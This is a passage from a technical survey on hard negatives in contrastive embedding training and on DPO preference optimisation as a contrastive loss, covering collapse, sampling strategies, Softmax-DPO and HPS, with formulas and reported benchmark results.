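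TriSampler uses a similar rule for text retrieval. It picks negatives that are about as far from the query as the positive is but differ in meaning from the positive.

The drawback of semi-hard selection is that it skips the network's worst errors and runs short of examples as training moves negatives out of the narrow band. Schroff and colleagues trained for 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and progress slowed drastically after the first 500.

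### Noise in the gradient

Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, offer two explanations for why the hardest negatives are so troublesome. The first concerns the direction of the push. Training pushes the negative along the line that joins it to the anchor, which has the direction

$$\frac{h}{\|h\|}, \qquad h = f(x^a)-f(x^n)$$

Embeddings are noisy during training, so the push actually points along $h+z$, where $z$ is the noise. Suppose the noise shifts an embedding sideways by 0.1. This turns the push by about 6 degrees if the negative is at a distance of 1, but by about 63 degrees if the distance is 0.05. Successive pushes on a very close negative therefore point in almost random directions and do little to separate it from the anchor.

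The second explanation is that the push on a hard negative is too weak. The gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the distance, so if the positive is at a distance of 0.9 and the negative at 0.1, the pull on the positive is nine times as strong as the push on the negative. Over many triplets, the pulls outweigh the pushes and all the embeddings gather at one point. To remedy this, Wu and colleagues use plain distances in the triplet loss instead of squared ones, so that the push has the same strength at any distance.

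The two explanations require different remedies. Plain distances give a very close negative a full-strength push, but the direction of that push is still mostly noise, so Wu and colleagues also changed how they choose negatives.

### Distance-weighted sampling

Random negatives have the opposite problem, because almost all of them are too far away. If embeddings of length 1 spread evenly over a sphere in $n$ dimensions, the distance $d$ between two of them has the density

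$$q(d) \propto d^{\,n-2}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}d^2\right)^{\frac{n-3}{2}}$$

In 128 dimensions, about 95% of distances fall between 1.29 and 1.54, so random sampling almost never produces a close negative.

Distance-weighted sampling corrects for this by giving each negative a weight that is the inverse of the density at its distance:

$$\Pr(x^n \mid x^a) \propto \min\left(\lambda,\; \frac{1}{q(d)}\right)$$

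Negatives at rare distances get more weight, so the chosen negatives cover a wide range of distances. The cap $\lambda$ keeps the closest negatives, which have noisy gradients, from dominating the sample. Without it, a negative at distance 1.0 would get about 90 million times as much weight as one at 1.41.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Stanford Online Products, a dataset of 120,053 product photos. The table gives the percentage of test photos whose nearest neighbour showed the same product. The last row uses their own margin loss, which pushes positives inside a learned distance boundary and negatives outside it, each by at least a set margin.

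| Loss | Random negatives | Semi-hard | Distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss with a fixed threshold | 30.1 | 49.4 | 39.2 |
| Triplet loss, squared distances | Not tested | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Triplet loss, plain distances | Not tested | 47.4 | 54.5 |
| Margin loss | 37.5 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

Plain distances helped only with the new sampling, which fits the argument about noise. Distance-weighted sampling added 4 to 7 points to the triplet losses but only 0.7 to the margin loss, so a better loss removed most of its advantage. Distance-weighted sampling did badly with the fixed threshold, and Wu and colleagues say they could not find good settings for that threshold. The comparison shows that the remedy works reasonably well, but it doesn't directly test the explanation of collapse because it has no run with the hardest negatives.

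### Making the hardest triplets usable

*Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues, 2020) argues against avoiding the hardest negatives. A search would return the wrong result in these cases, and a network that never trains on them may never correct those errors. The paper traces the training failure to two causes and changes the loss to address it.

The first cause is normalization, the scaling of every embedding to length 1, which leaves only the sideways part of each push. At a similarity of 0.99, that is 14% of the push. (On the sphere, this is the same weakness that Wu and colleagues found in squared distances, since the squared distance equals $2-2s$.)

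Xuan and colleagues call the second cause entanglement. Training can't move embeddings one by one. It changes the network's weights, and a change of weights tends to move similar photos in similar ways. If the network moves the anchor towards the positive, a negative right beside the anchor comes along. They model this by adding part of the positive's change in similarity to the negative's:

$$\Delta s_n^{\text{total}} = \Delta s_n + p\, s_p s_n\, \Delta s_p$$

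Here $s_p$ and $s_n$ are the anchor's similarities to the positive and the negative, and $p$ sets the strength of the entanglement. Suppose $s_p$ is 0.8, $s_n$ is 0.95, and the positive and the negative lie in perpendicular directions from the anchor. In multiples of a small step size, the loss alone would raise $s_p$ by 0.72 and lower $s_n$ by 0.195. With $p = 0.5$, entanglement adds 0.27 to the change in $s_n$, so $s_n$ rises by 0.08 instead of falling. The loss still improves because $s_p$ rises faster, but both similarities move toward 1.

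The value of $p$ is assumed, but Xuan and colleagues also plotted real triplets over the first 12 steps of training. With the hardest negatives, those triplets did move towards the point where both similarities equal 1.

Their solution is to drop the positive from the loss whenever the negative scores higher:

$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda s_n & \text{if } s_n > s_p \\ -\log \dfrac{e^{s_p}}{e^{s_p}+e^{s_n}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

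In the first line, $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, set to 1 in the experiments. This line doesn't pull the positive toward the anchor, so the negative isn't pulled along with it, and the push can separate the negative from the anchor. The second line is InfoNCE with one negative and a temperature of 1. The table compares the full loss, trained on the hardest negatives in each batch, with semi-hard selection. The scores are again the percentage of searches with a correct first result.

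| Photos | Semi-hard | Hardest negatives, changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel rooms (Hotels-50K) | 18.8 | 29.2 |
| Cars (CAR196) | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| Birds (CUB200) | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| Products (Stanford Online Products) | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Clothes (In-shop) | 90.6 | 90.9 |

The gain was largest for hotel rooms, where many negatives still outscored the positive late in training. Rooms in the same hotel can look quite different, and rooms in different hotels can look alike. With the unchanged loss, the hardest negatives made training collapse on hotels, cars and birds, the three collections where the negative outscored the positive in a high share of triplets at the start. The hardest negatives therefore don't always cause collapse, and the risk depends on how often they outscore the positive when training begins.

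It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the hard negatives. Xuan and colleagues point out that the new loss also stops forcing very different photos of one class together, which may reduce overfitting. On car photos, the loss left positives more spread out in the training data but slightly closer together in classes the network had never seen.

### Collapse to a few dimensions

An embedding model can also collapse partially. In dimensional collapse, different inputs still get different embeddings, but these occupy only some of the available dimensions, as if points in a room all lay on one sheet of paper. Researchers detect this from the singular values of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which measure the spread in each independent direction and are zero for unused directions.

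In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained Chen and colleagues' two-crop method on ImageNet with 128-dimensional embeddings and found that some singular values dropped to zero. The negatives had kept the embeddings from collapsing to a single point, but the embeddings still spanned fewer than 128 dimensions. Jing and colleagues then derived two causes of this collapse in simplified networks with only linear layers.

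- **Strong distortion of the crops.** The network's weights grow in directions where photos differ from one another more than two crops of one photo do. Where the crops differ more, the weights shrink towards zero, and the embeddings lose that direction.
- **Several layers.** In a two-layer network, the strength $\sigma_1$ of a direction in the first layer grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma_1\sigma_2^2$, where $\sigma_2$ is its strength in the second layer. If both start at 0.1 instead of 1, growth is a thousand times slower, so weak directions stay weak. This happens even when the distortions are mild.

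Neither derivation involves hard negatives or scales the embeddings to a fixed length. In the experiment described earlier, Jiang and colleagues prevented dimensional collapse with hard negatives, but only when they fixed or limited the length of the embeddings. They also found that ordinary unsupervised training avoided dimensional collapse from a suitable starting point, so initialization matters too.

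Moderately hard negatives can spread embeddings over more dimensions, but the very hardest can collapse them to a single point, as Schroff et al. and Xuan et al. observed. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, is therefore too general when it says that hard negatives reduce both dimensional collapse and the crowding of embeddings into dense groups.

### Collapse in recent text-embedding models

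Work on text embeddings in 2025 and 2026 mostly traces collapse to causes other than hard negatives. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on Romanian language models, found that the embeddings had already collapsed before contrastive training started. The 560-million-parameter model predicted text better than the 160-million-parameter one, but at first it separated positives from negatives less well. *Learning to Compress* (2025) found dimensional collapse in 60,000 embeddings from a language model and linked it to an earlier training stage, in which the model learns to compress long texts into a few vectors.

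In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), contrastive training without labels made the word embeddings of Llama models less crowded, while contrastive training with labels made them more crowded. Yet the models trained with labels generally did best on the paper's tests. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that how spread out embeddings should be depends on the task, so crowded embeddings aren't necessarily a sign of failed training.

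*Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) uses "collapse" in yet another sense. Many encoders average the vectors of a text's tokens, which can hide differences between texts. This happens less in contrastively trained encoders because their token vectors within a text lie closer together.

Text retrievers may avoid collapsing to a point because they start from pretrained language models, many train first on easier negatives, and most batches mix hard negatives with easy ones. For InfoNCE with $K$ negatives, a collapsed model has a loss of $\log(K+1)$, which is 4.85 for 127 negatives. A retriever that already ranks most random passages below the positive has a much lower loss, so collapsing would raise its loss.

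### Shortcut learning

A model can also spread its embeddings well and still learn the wrong features, for example by matching crops on colour alone. Robinson, Sun and colleagues studied how the hardness of negatives affects such shortcuts in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021). They used artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten options for each, and tested how well a linear classifier could predict each feature from the embeddings.

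With a high temperature or a low κ, the embeddings represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. The reverse was true with a low temperature or a high κ. Harder negatives therefore made the encoder learn the difficult features, shape and texture, but lose some of the information about colour, the easy feature.

Robinson and colleagues prove that if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimizes the loss discards that feature. The proof assumes an unlimited number of negatives, evenly distributed features and embeddings of length 1. For example, if a red car's negatives are all red, colour can't help distinguish the car from them. The loss is lowest when the items of each colour spread over the whole sphere, so an embedding's position no longer reveals the item's colour.

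This may explain why Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever had poor top-100 accuracy when it trained with only BM25 passages as negatives, which all share words with the question. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* also warns that a model that sees only near-positives may fail to learn good general representations.

More training doesn't necessarily help. Robinson and colleagues also prove that an encoder can minimize the ordinary loss whether or not it represents a given feature. Among 33 encoders, those with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture.

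Their remedy makes every comparison harder in the direction the encoder already uses. It subtracts a small number $\varepsilon$ from the positive's similarity and adds it to each negative's, then averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. This improved all three features at each of the three temperatures tested. On ImageNet100, the gain was small, from 80.4% to 81.1%.

In text retrieval, a model can use the style of the negatives as a shortcut. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared hard negatives written by a language model with mined ones on four retrieval tests. Training on mined negatives gave an NDCG@10 between 0.56 and 0.77, while training only on model-written ones gave at most 0.07. Mixing the two raised the score slightly on one test and lowered it on the other three, by up to 3.6 points.

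When all the negatives are machine-written and the positives are not, a retriever can lower its loss by recognising machine-written text, without learning which passages answer a query. Many of the machine-written passages were also poor negatives. About 24% formed separate clusters in the embedding space, often because they were too general or off topic. The better negatives changed a specific fact, such as a name or a date.

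In the mixed training, the written negatives' share of the softmax fell from 0.058 to 0.00004. Zhang and colleagues argue that these negatives still did harm at this stage because their gradients stayed as large as those of mined negatives but no longer pointed in a useful direction. This is hard to reconcile with the InfoNCE gradient, in which each negative's contribution is proportional to its softmax probability. The reported gradients may leave out that factor, in which case the written negatives probably did their harm earlier in training.

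Zhang and colleagues' own method has the language model list what the query requires and then write a negative that violates one requirement. It also adds a training term that makes the written negatives harder to recognise by their similarity scores. With both steps, the written negatives beat mined negatives by 1 to 3 points.

### What each failure depends on

The failures need different conditions, which determine whether they can occur outside embedding training.

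| Failure | Does it need normalized embeddings? | Does it need a shared encoder? | Does it need a particular loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse to a point | No | Not strictly, but shared weights make it easier | A loss that falls as all distances shrink, as the triplet loss does when negatives are closer than positives |
| Push lost to normalization | Yes | No | A loss on cosine similarity or squared distance; plain distance avoids it |
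| Noisy direction of the push | No | No | A loss on distances, especially plain ones |
| Entanglement | No | Yes | A loss that pulls the positive while it pushes the negative |
| Dimensional collapse | No, and normalization can help prevent it | Yes, in Jing and colleagues' analysis | They derive it for InfoNCE |
| Shortcut learning | No, though the proofs assume them | Yes, because the features must carry over between examples | A loss that rewards only telling items apart |

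Entanglement and shortcut learning are the only two of these failures that don't require the model to represent each item as a point in space. A language model also uses the same weights to compute the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and a later section explains how this can lower the probability of the chosen one.

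## The DPO loss as a contrastive loss

The DPO loss has the same formula as InfoNCE with a single negative. With one negative, dividing the top and bottom of the InfoNCE fraction by $e^{s_0/\tau}$ gives

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau}+e^{s_1/\tau}} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_0-s_1)/\tau}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_0-s_1}{\tau}\right)$$

The contrastive loss becomes the DPO loss when the prompt is the anchor and each response's score $s$ is its log-ratio, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, instead of a cosine similarity. If $1/\tau=\beta$, each $s/\tau$ is an implicit reward $\hat r$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$.

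β is therefore an inverse temperature. A β of 0.1 corresponds to τ = 10, far above the values that trainers use for embeddings, but the scores are also on a different scale. Two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, whereas a log-ratio adds up over all the tokens of a response. If each token in a 210-token response becomes 10% more likely, the log-ratio is already 20.

*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024), which trains models that answer questions about images, also compares the two formulas and finds that they differ mainly in what counts as a negative. Contrastive learning uses a distorted copy of an image as the positive, whereas this method uses the model's answer to the distorted copy as the rejected response.

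Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive DPO from a more general loss called InfoNCA. It takes $K$ responses to one prompt, each with a numerical reward $r_i$:

$$L_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}\;\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}$$

The first fraction is the target probability for response $i$, and the second is the policy's current probability. As α approaches zero, the target for the best response approaches 1, and with two responses the formula becomes the DPO loss. At larger α, the targets also reflect how much better one response is than another. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 and α = 1, the targets are 0.55 and 0.45, and the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 0.2. DPO's targets are 1 and 0 even for a near tie, so its loss keeps falling as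 the gap between the implicit rewards grows.

### The rejected response as a random sample

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, reach the DPO loss by another route, which gives the rejected response a different purpose. They start from ordinary maximum likelihood, which fits a model to examples by making those examples as probable as possible. The examples are chosen responses, and the model is

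$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

Here μ is any distribution from which the trainer can sample responses, such as the reference model. The normalizing constant $Z_\theta(x)$ is the average of $e^{\hat r}$ over responses from μ, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Leaving out a term that training can't change, the loss for a chosen response is

$$-\hat r_w+\log Z_\theta(x)$$

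Computing $Z_\theta(x)$ exactly would require every possible response. Chen, Liu and colleagues estimate it from the chosen response and $M$ samples from μ. With one sample, the estimate is $\tfrac12(e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l})$, and the loss becomes

$$-\hat r_w+\log\tfrac12\left(e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l}\right) = -\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)-\log 2$$

This is the DPO loss minus a constant, which has no effect on training. The rejected response is simply a sample for estimating $Z_\theta(x)$.

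In the one-word example from the first section, the policy raised the probability of "No" from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowered that of "Never" from 0.10 to 0.05, with β = 0.1. The two responses give an estimate of 0.976. If the probabilities of all other replies fell by the same proportion, from a total of 0.40 to 0.35, and μ is the reference model, the true value is 0.997.

The derivation needs four assumptions:

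- The chosen response comes from the best policy, $\pi^*$.
- The rejected response comes from μ, independently of the chosen one.
- Before anyone looks at the two responses, each is equally likely to be the one from $\pi^*$.
- $p_\theta$ gives a probability above zero to every response that $\pi^*$ can produce.

Ordinary preference data violate the first two. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model generates both responses and a rater chooses between them. The chosen response is therefore the better of two ordinary samples, and the rejected response is the worse.

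The derivation also leads to a different policy from the Bradley-Terry one unless β is 1. If the four assumptions hold, the loss is lowest when $p_\theta$, rather than the policy itself, equals $\pi^*$. With the reference model as μ, this means

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. At β = 0.1, differences between the policy's log-ratios would have to be ten times those of $\pi^*$. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the same loss is lowest at $\pi^*$ itself.

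At β = 1 the two derivations agree, but $Z_\theta(x)$ is then exactly 1 because the policy's probabilities sum to one. With nothing to estimate, the exact loss would amount to ordinary training on the chosen responses, so estimating a constant can't be the whole reason rejected responses are useful. The idea does suggest a way to choose them, since samples with a high $e^{\hat r}$ contribute most to the constant. The next section covers a sampler that Chen, Liu and colleagues build on this.

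### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. Applying this to the difference between the implicit rewards gives the DPO gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)}_{\text{weight}}\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The frozen reference model affects the gradient only through the weight on each preference pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weight can cause the language model to degenerate.

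The weight is the softmax probability of the rejected response, which also determines how strongly InfoNCE pushes a negative away. InfoNCE divides the push among an anchor's negatives, with most of it going to the hardest. DPO has only one rejected response per pair, so that response receives the whole push, and its hardness affects only how much the pair counts relative to the others in the batch.

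At the start of DPO training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every weight is σ(0), or 0.5. A rejected response that is almost right has the same weight as a string of random characters. InfoNCE, however, can weight negatives by hardness from the first step, because an encoder usually gives different negatives different similarities even then.

Rejected responses with equal weights can still differ in usefulness, because the two gradients in the brackets depend on the texts. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write code, with correct programs as the chosen responses and various texts as the rejected ones. When the rejected texts were gibberish of the same length as the original rejected programs, the models improved little more than they did from further training on the chosen responses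 alone.

As training proceeds, the weights diverge. The margin in the table is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's.

| Log-ratio margin | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +5 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| +20 | 0.12 | 0.000000002 |

At β = 0.1, the pair at −10 has about six times the weight of the one at +20. Each pair starts with a weight of 0.5 and no weight can exceed 1, so a pair's weight can at most double. DPO therefore emphasises hard pairs mainly by reducing the weight of pairs the model has already learned.

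"Learned" here means that the policy has moved in the right direction since training began, but perhaps not far enough. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100. If training brings both to −110, the margin is +20 and the weight has dropped to 0.12, although the policy still gives the two responses the same probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the comparison with the reference model by arguing that a loss without it could reward the policy for preferences it had before training.

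The chosen and rejected responses share one weight, but their gradients can have different effects. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, saved copies of a model during DPO training and tested whether the chosen and rejected halves of the gradient each moved it towards the answers it gave at the end of training. For new prompts from the training dataset, the chosen half accounted for most of this movement. For prompts from a different dataset, the rejected half moved the model away from its final answers at first and towards them later in training. The final answers aren't necessarily good, so moving towards them doesn't always improve the model.

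### What several negatives add

Softmax-DPO restores the competition between negatives that DPO lacks. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, derive it from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. Adding up the probabilities of all rankings that put the chosen response first gives a softmax, so the loss with $K$ rejected responses is

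$$L_{\text{S-DPO}}=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_1}+\dots+e^{\hat r_K}}$$

This is InfoNCE with implicit rewards as scores, and with $K=1$ it is the DPO loss. Its gradient is

$$-\beta\,(1-P_w)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\Big],\qquad q_j=\frac{e^{\hat r_j}}{e^{\hat r_1}+\dots+e^{\hat r_K}}$$

where $P_w$ is the fraction inside the logarithm. Three rejected responses with implicit rewards of 1, 0 and −1 receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the push. At the start they receive a third each, since all implicit rewards are zero. The total weight $1-P_w$ starts at $K/(K+1)$, which is 0.75 for three negatives instead of DPO's 0.5.

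Chen, Tan and colleagues used the loss to train a language model as a recommender. The prompt lists what a user has watched, read or listened to, followed by a set of candidates for the next item. The model must answer with the title of the correct one. The rejected responses are other candidates picked at random. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the middle row, DPO uses the same three negatives as Softmax-DPO but puts each in a separate pair.

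| Training | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one negative | 63.4 | 49.5 | 63.8 |
| DPO, three negatives | 64.1 | 49.5 | 66.3 |
| Softmax-DPO, three negatives | 64.8 | 52.6 | 66.6 |

On Goodreads, nearly all of the gain comes from the additional negatives, and on MovieLens all of it comes from the softmax. The differences on LastFM may be too small to interpret, because Softmax-DPO scored 66.3 there in the paper's main comparison, and the gap between that score and its score in this experiment is larger than its lead over DPO. Softmax-DPO also takes less compute than the three separate pairs, because the model processes the chosen response once instead of three times. On LastFM, accuracy kept improving up to 15 negatives, the most the team tried.

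Chen, Tan and colleagues also report that the validation loss fell faster and further with Softmax-DPO than with DPO. If each curve shows the method's own loss, this is weak evidence for Softmax-DPO. With $K$ negatives, the loss starts at $\log(K+1)$, which is 1.39 for Softmax-DPO with three negatives and 0.69 for DPO with one, so Softmax-DPO's loss has further to fall.

Recommendation is well suited to using more negatives because any title other than the right one is wrong. The benefit is less clear for chat responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model with one, two or three randomly selected rejected responses per prompt. Its win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, were 33.7%, 33.7% and 34.4%, respectively.

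In experiments by Chen, He and colleagues, InfoNCA scored 7.63 out of 10 on the conversation test MT-bench, compared with 7.34 for DPO. Giving DPO more pairs from the same responses did not close the gap, as it scored 7.22 with three pairs per prompt and 7.38 with all six. But InfoNCA also uses the numerical rewards, so the additional responses may not explain the whole gain.

### Three meanings of "hard"

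A hard negative for an embedding model is one with high similarity to the anchor, and the loss uses this same similarity. Researchers use "hard" to describe at least three different properties of a rejected response.

A rejected response can be a hard negative in three ways. It can have a high implicit reward relative to the chosen response, which is the hardness that the DPO weight measures. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap between the two implicit rewards to select training pairs. A rejected response can also score nearly as high as the chosen one under a separate reward model. Finally, it can be similar to the chosen response, either in wording or in hidden states, the vectors that the language model computes internally as it processes a text.

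An example from Cai and colleagues shows how these can disagree. The task is to write code that returns the largest number in a list `xs`. The chosen response is `max(xs)` and the rejected one is `min(xs)`.

| Meaning of "hard" | Is `min(xs)` a hard negative? |
|---|---|
| High implicit reward | Unclear at the start of training, when both responses have an implicit reward of zero |
| High reward-model score | No, if the reward model recognises that the code returns the smallest number |
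| Similar text | Yes, since only one word differs |

Another wrong answer, `max(0, max(xs))`, fails only when every number in the list is negative. Its behavior is closer to correct than that of `min(xs)`, though its text differs more from the correct answer.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found a pair in a real dataset on which the reward model and the implicit reward sharply disagreed. The reward model scored the chosen response 6.2 points above the rejected one, which makes the rejected response an easy negative. The implicit reward put the rejected response 5.5 points ahead, which makes it a very hard negative. The rejected response was the correct answer, so the reward model was wrong. At that implicit reward margin, DPO would give this false negative a weight of 0.996.

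Such disagreements make it risky to select pairs by subtracting the implicit margin from the reward model's margin. This pair would score 6.2 − (−5.5), or 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. Huang and colleagues subtract the absolute values instead, which gives 0.7 and ranks the pair below average. In their test, GPT-4's judgments matched the reward model's labels more often for pairs selected this way.

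Reward models also differ in the margins they assign to the same pair. *Less is More* (2025) shows that a pair with the largest possible margin under one reward model can be ambiguous under another that does about as well on a standard benchmark.

Similar wording in the chosen and rejected responses can be harmful by itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues made rejected responses by swapping two tokens in the chosen one. A model trained on these pairs won only 1.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while one trained on random picks from a set that included the swapped responses won 23.6%. The researchers distinguish such near-copies from semantically hard negatives. A later section explains why near-copies hurt training.

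High implicit reward is also easy to confuse with high probability. Chen, Tan and colleagues describe rejected titles with a high implicit reward as the ones the model is more likely to output. This holds if the reference model gives all titles about the same probability, but their reference model had already learned to recommend. In the published version of their paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise define hard negatives by the policy's log-likelihood, whereas the 2025 sampler ranks responses by implicit reward. In the one-word example, "No" starts with a probability of 0.50 and "Never" with 0.10, but both start with an implicit reward of zero.

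### Structural differences from embedding training

Even with the same formula, DPO differs from contrastive embedding training in four ways that affect how hard negatives work.

DPO compares only responses to the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the reward cancels only because both responses share the prompt, so a comparison across prompts would leave a difference between two unknown constants. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) nevertheless compares chosen and rejected responses across all the prompts in a batch, using an embedding model to measure how closely the prompts are related. With two examples per GPU, it did slightly worse than DPO, which used eight throughout, but it did better with four or more. Comparisons across prompts can evidently help, even without the cancellation that justifies the DPO loss.

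Standard DPO has no shared in-batch negatives either. A retriever can encode 64 queries and 64 passages separately, then compute all 4,096 similarities with little compute. A language model has to process each response together with its prompt, as a cross-encoder does, so scoring all 64 responses against all 64 prompts takes 4,096 forward passes. Most of the in-batch negatives would also answer the wrong question, and at the start of training DPO would weight them as heavily as hard negatives.

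Responses to other prompts might still be somewhat useful as negatives. When Cai and colleagues reassigned their rejected programs to other prompts, the programs still trained better models than gibberish did, even with their tokens shuffled. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) uses 11 negatives per training example, of four types, one of which comes from the batch.

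The third difference is that DPO uses a reference model. An encoder's loss depends on how similar two items are now, while DPO's depends on how far the policy has moved since training began. A trainer who mines responses to which the policy currently assigns high probability may therefore not select the ones with the largest DPO weights.

Finally, a language model's probabilities must add up to one over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues show that this doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can represent, because it only fixes the constant that the Bradley-Terry model ignores. In terms of implicit rewards, the condition is

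$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}=1$$

Cosine similarities have no fixed total, so an encoder can lower one negative's similarity to the anchor without raising any other item's. A policy's probabilities over replies must sum to 1, so if it lowers the probability of "Never" from 0.10 to 0.05, the 0.05 it removes has to go to other replies, though nothing in the loss requires it to go to "No".

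## Methods that choose harder rejected responses

Trainers who have several responses to a prompt commonly pair the best with the worst, which makes the difference in quality as large as possible. Several recent methods choose harder rejected responses instead. HPS measures hardness with the score of a separate reward model, MC-PO uses the implicit reward, LarPO varies the temperature at which the model generates text, and a method for mathematics uses an automatic checker.

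### HPS: sampling by reward-model score

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, adapt Robinson and colleagues' sampler to preference data. Each training example has a prompt, a chosen response and $N$ rejected responses, and a reward model has given each rejected response a score $r_i$. The sampler draws response $i$ with probability

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\kappa r_i}}{e^{\kappa r_1}+\dots+e^{\kappa r_N}}$$

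The hardness parameter κ (γ in the paper) works as it does in Robinson and colleagues' sampler, except that the reward model's score replaces similarity to the anchor. With κ = 5, three rejected responses that score 1, 0.5 and 0 have sampling probabilities of 92%, 7.5% and 0.6%.

The loss is InfoNCE with implicit rewards as scores and an average over draws from $q$:

$$L_{\text{HPS}} = -\log\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+N\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)}\big]}$$

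The trainer draws only one rejected response per prompt to save computation. Training took 64 hours, compared with 63 for ordinary pairs and 168 for a loss that uses the full ranking.

With a single draw, the formula simplifies to $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\log N)$, which is the DPO loss with a target margin of $\log N$ added. If $N$ is 100, the chosen response's implicit reward must exceed the rejected response's by 4.6 before the pair's weight falls to 0.5, the weight every pair starts with in DPO. A large $N$ would therefore widen the margin regardless of which response the sampler picked. It is unclear whether the experiments include this effect, because $N$ cancels out in the paper's final version of the loss.

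Zou and colleagues also prove a counterpart of Robinson and colleagues' worst-case result. As κ grows, the loss approaches the highest value that any choice of rejected responses could give, and the best policy maximizes the gap between the chosen response's implicit reward and the highest implicit reward among the rejected ones. But Robinson and colleagues' sampler ranks negatives by the encoder's own similarities, while HPS ranks them with a fixed reward model. The proof treats the reward model's scores and the implicit rewards as interchangeable, which they aren't at the start of training, when all the implicit rewards are zero.

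The team generated 100 extra responses for each prompt in two datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which cover helpfulness and safety. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In the table, "reward" is the score from a reward model not used in training. The margin is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. Twenty people gave the ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training | Reward, HH-RLHF | Margin, HH-RLHF | Reward, PKU-SafeRLHF | Margin, PKU-SafeRLHF | Human rating |
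|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.425 | – | 0.406 | – | 3.63 |
| DPO, full ranking | 0.430 | −0.795 | 0.412 | −6.852 | 3.69 |
| DPO, best and worst response | 0.431 | 0.349 | 0.417 | −5.441 | 3.82 |
| DPO with HPS | 0.430 | 2.723 | 0.407 | −5.359 | 3.93 |

BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, was almost the same for best-worst pairs and HPS. The headline result is an 89% larger average margin on HH-RLHF across DPO and four related losses, but a percentage is hard to interpret because the margin can be negative. The average margin was −0.38 with best-worst pairs and 0.34 with HPS, and two-thirds of the difference came from DPO alone.

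### Does a larger margin show better answers?

The loss directly rewards a larger margin, so an increase mainly shows that training reduced the loss. The margin can grow while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. It is also measured on two given responses, which may be quite unlike what the model writes in use.

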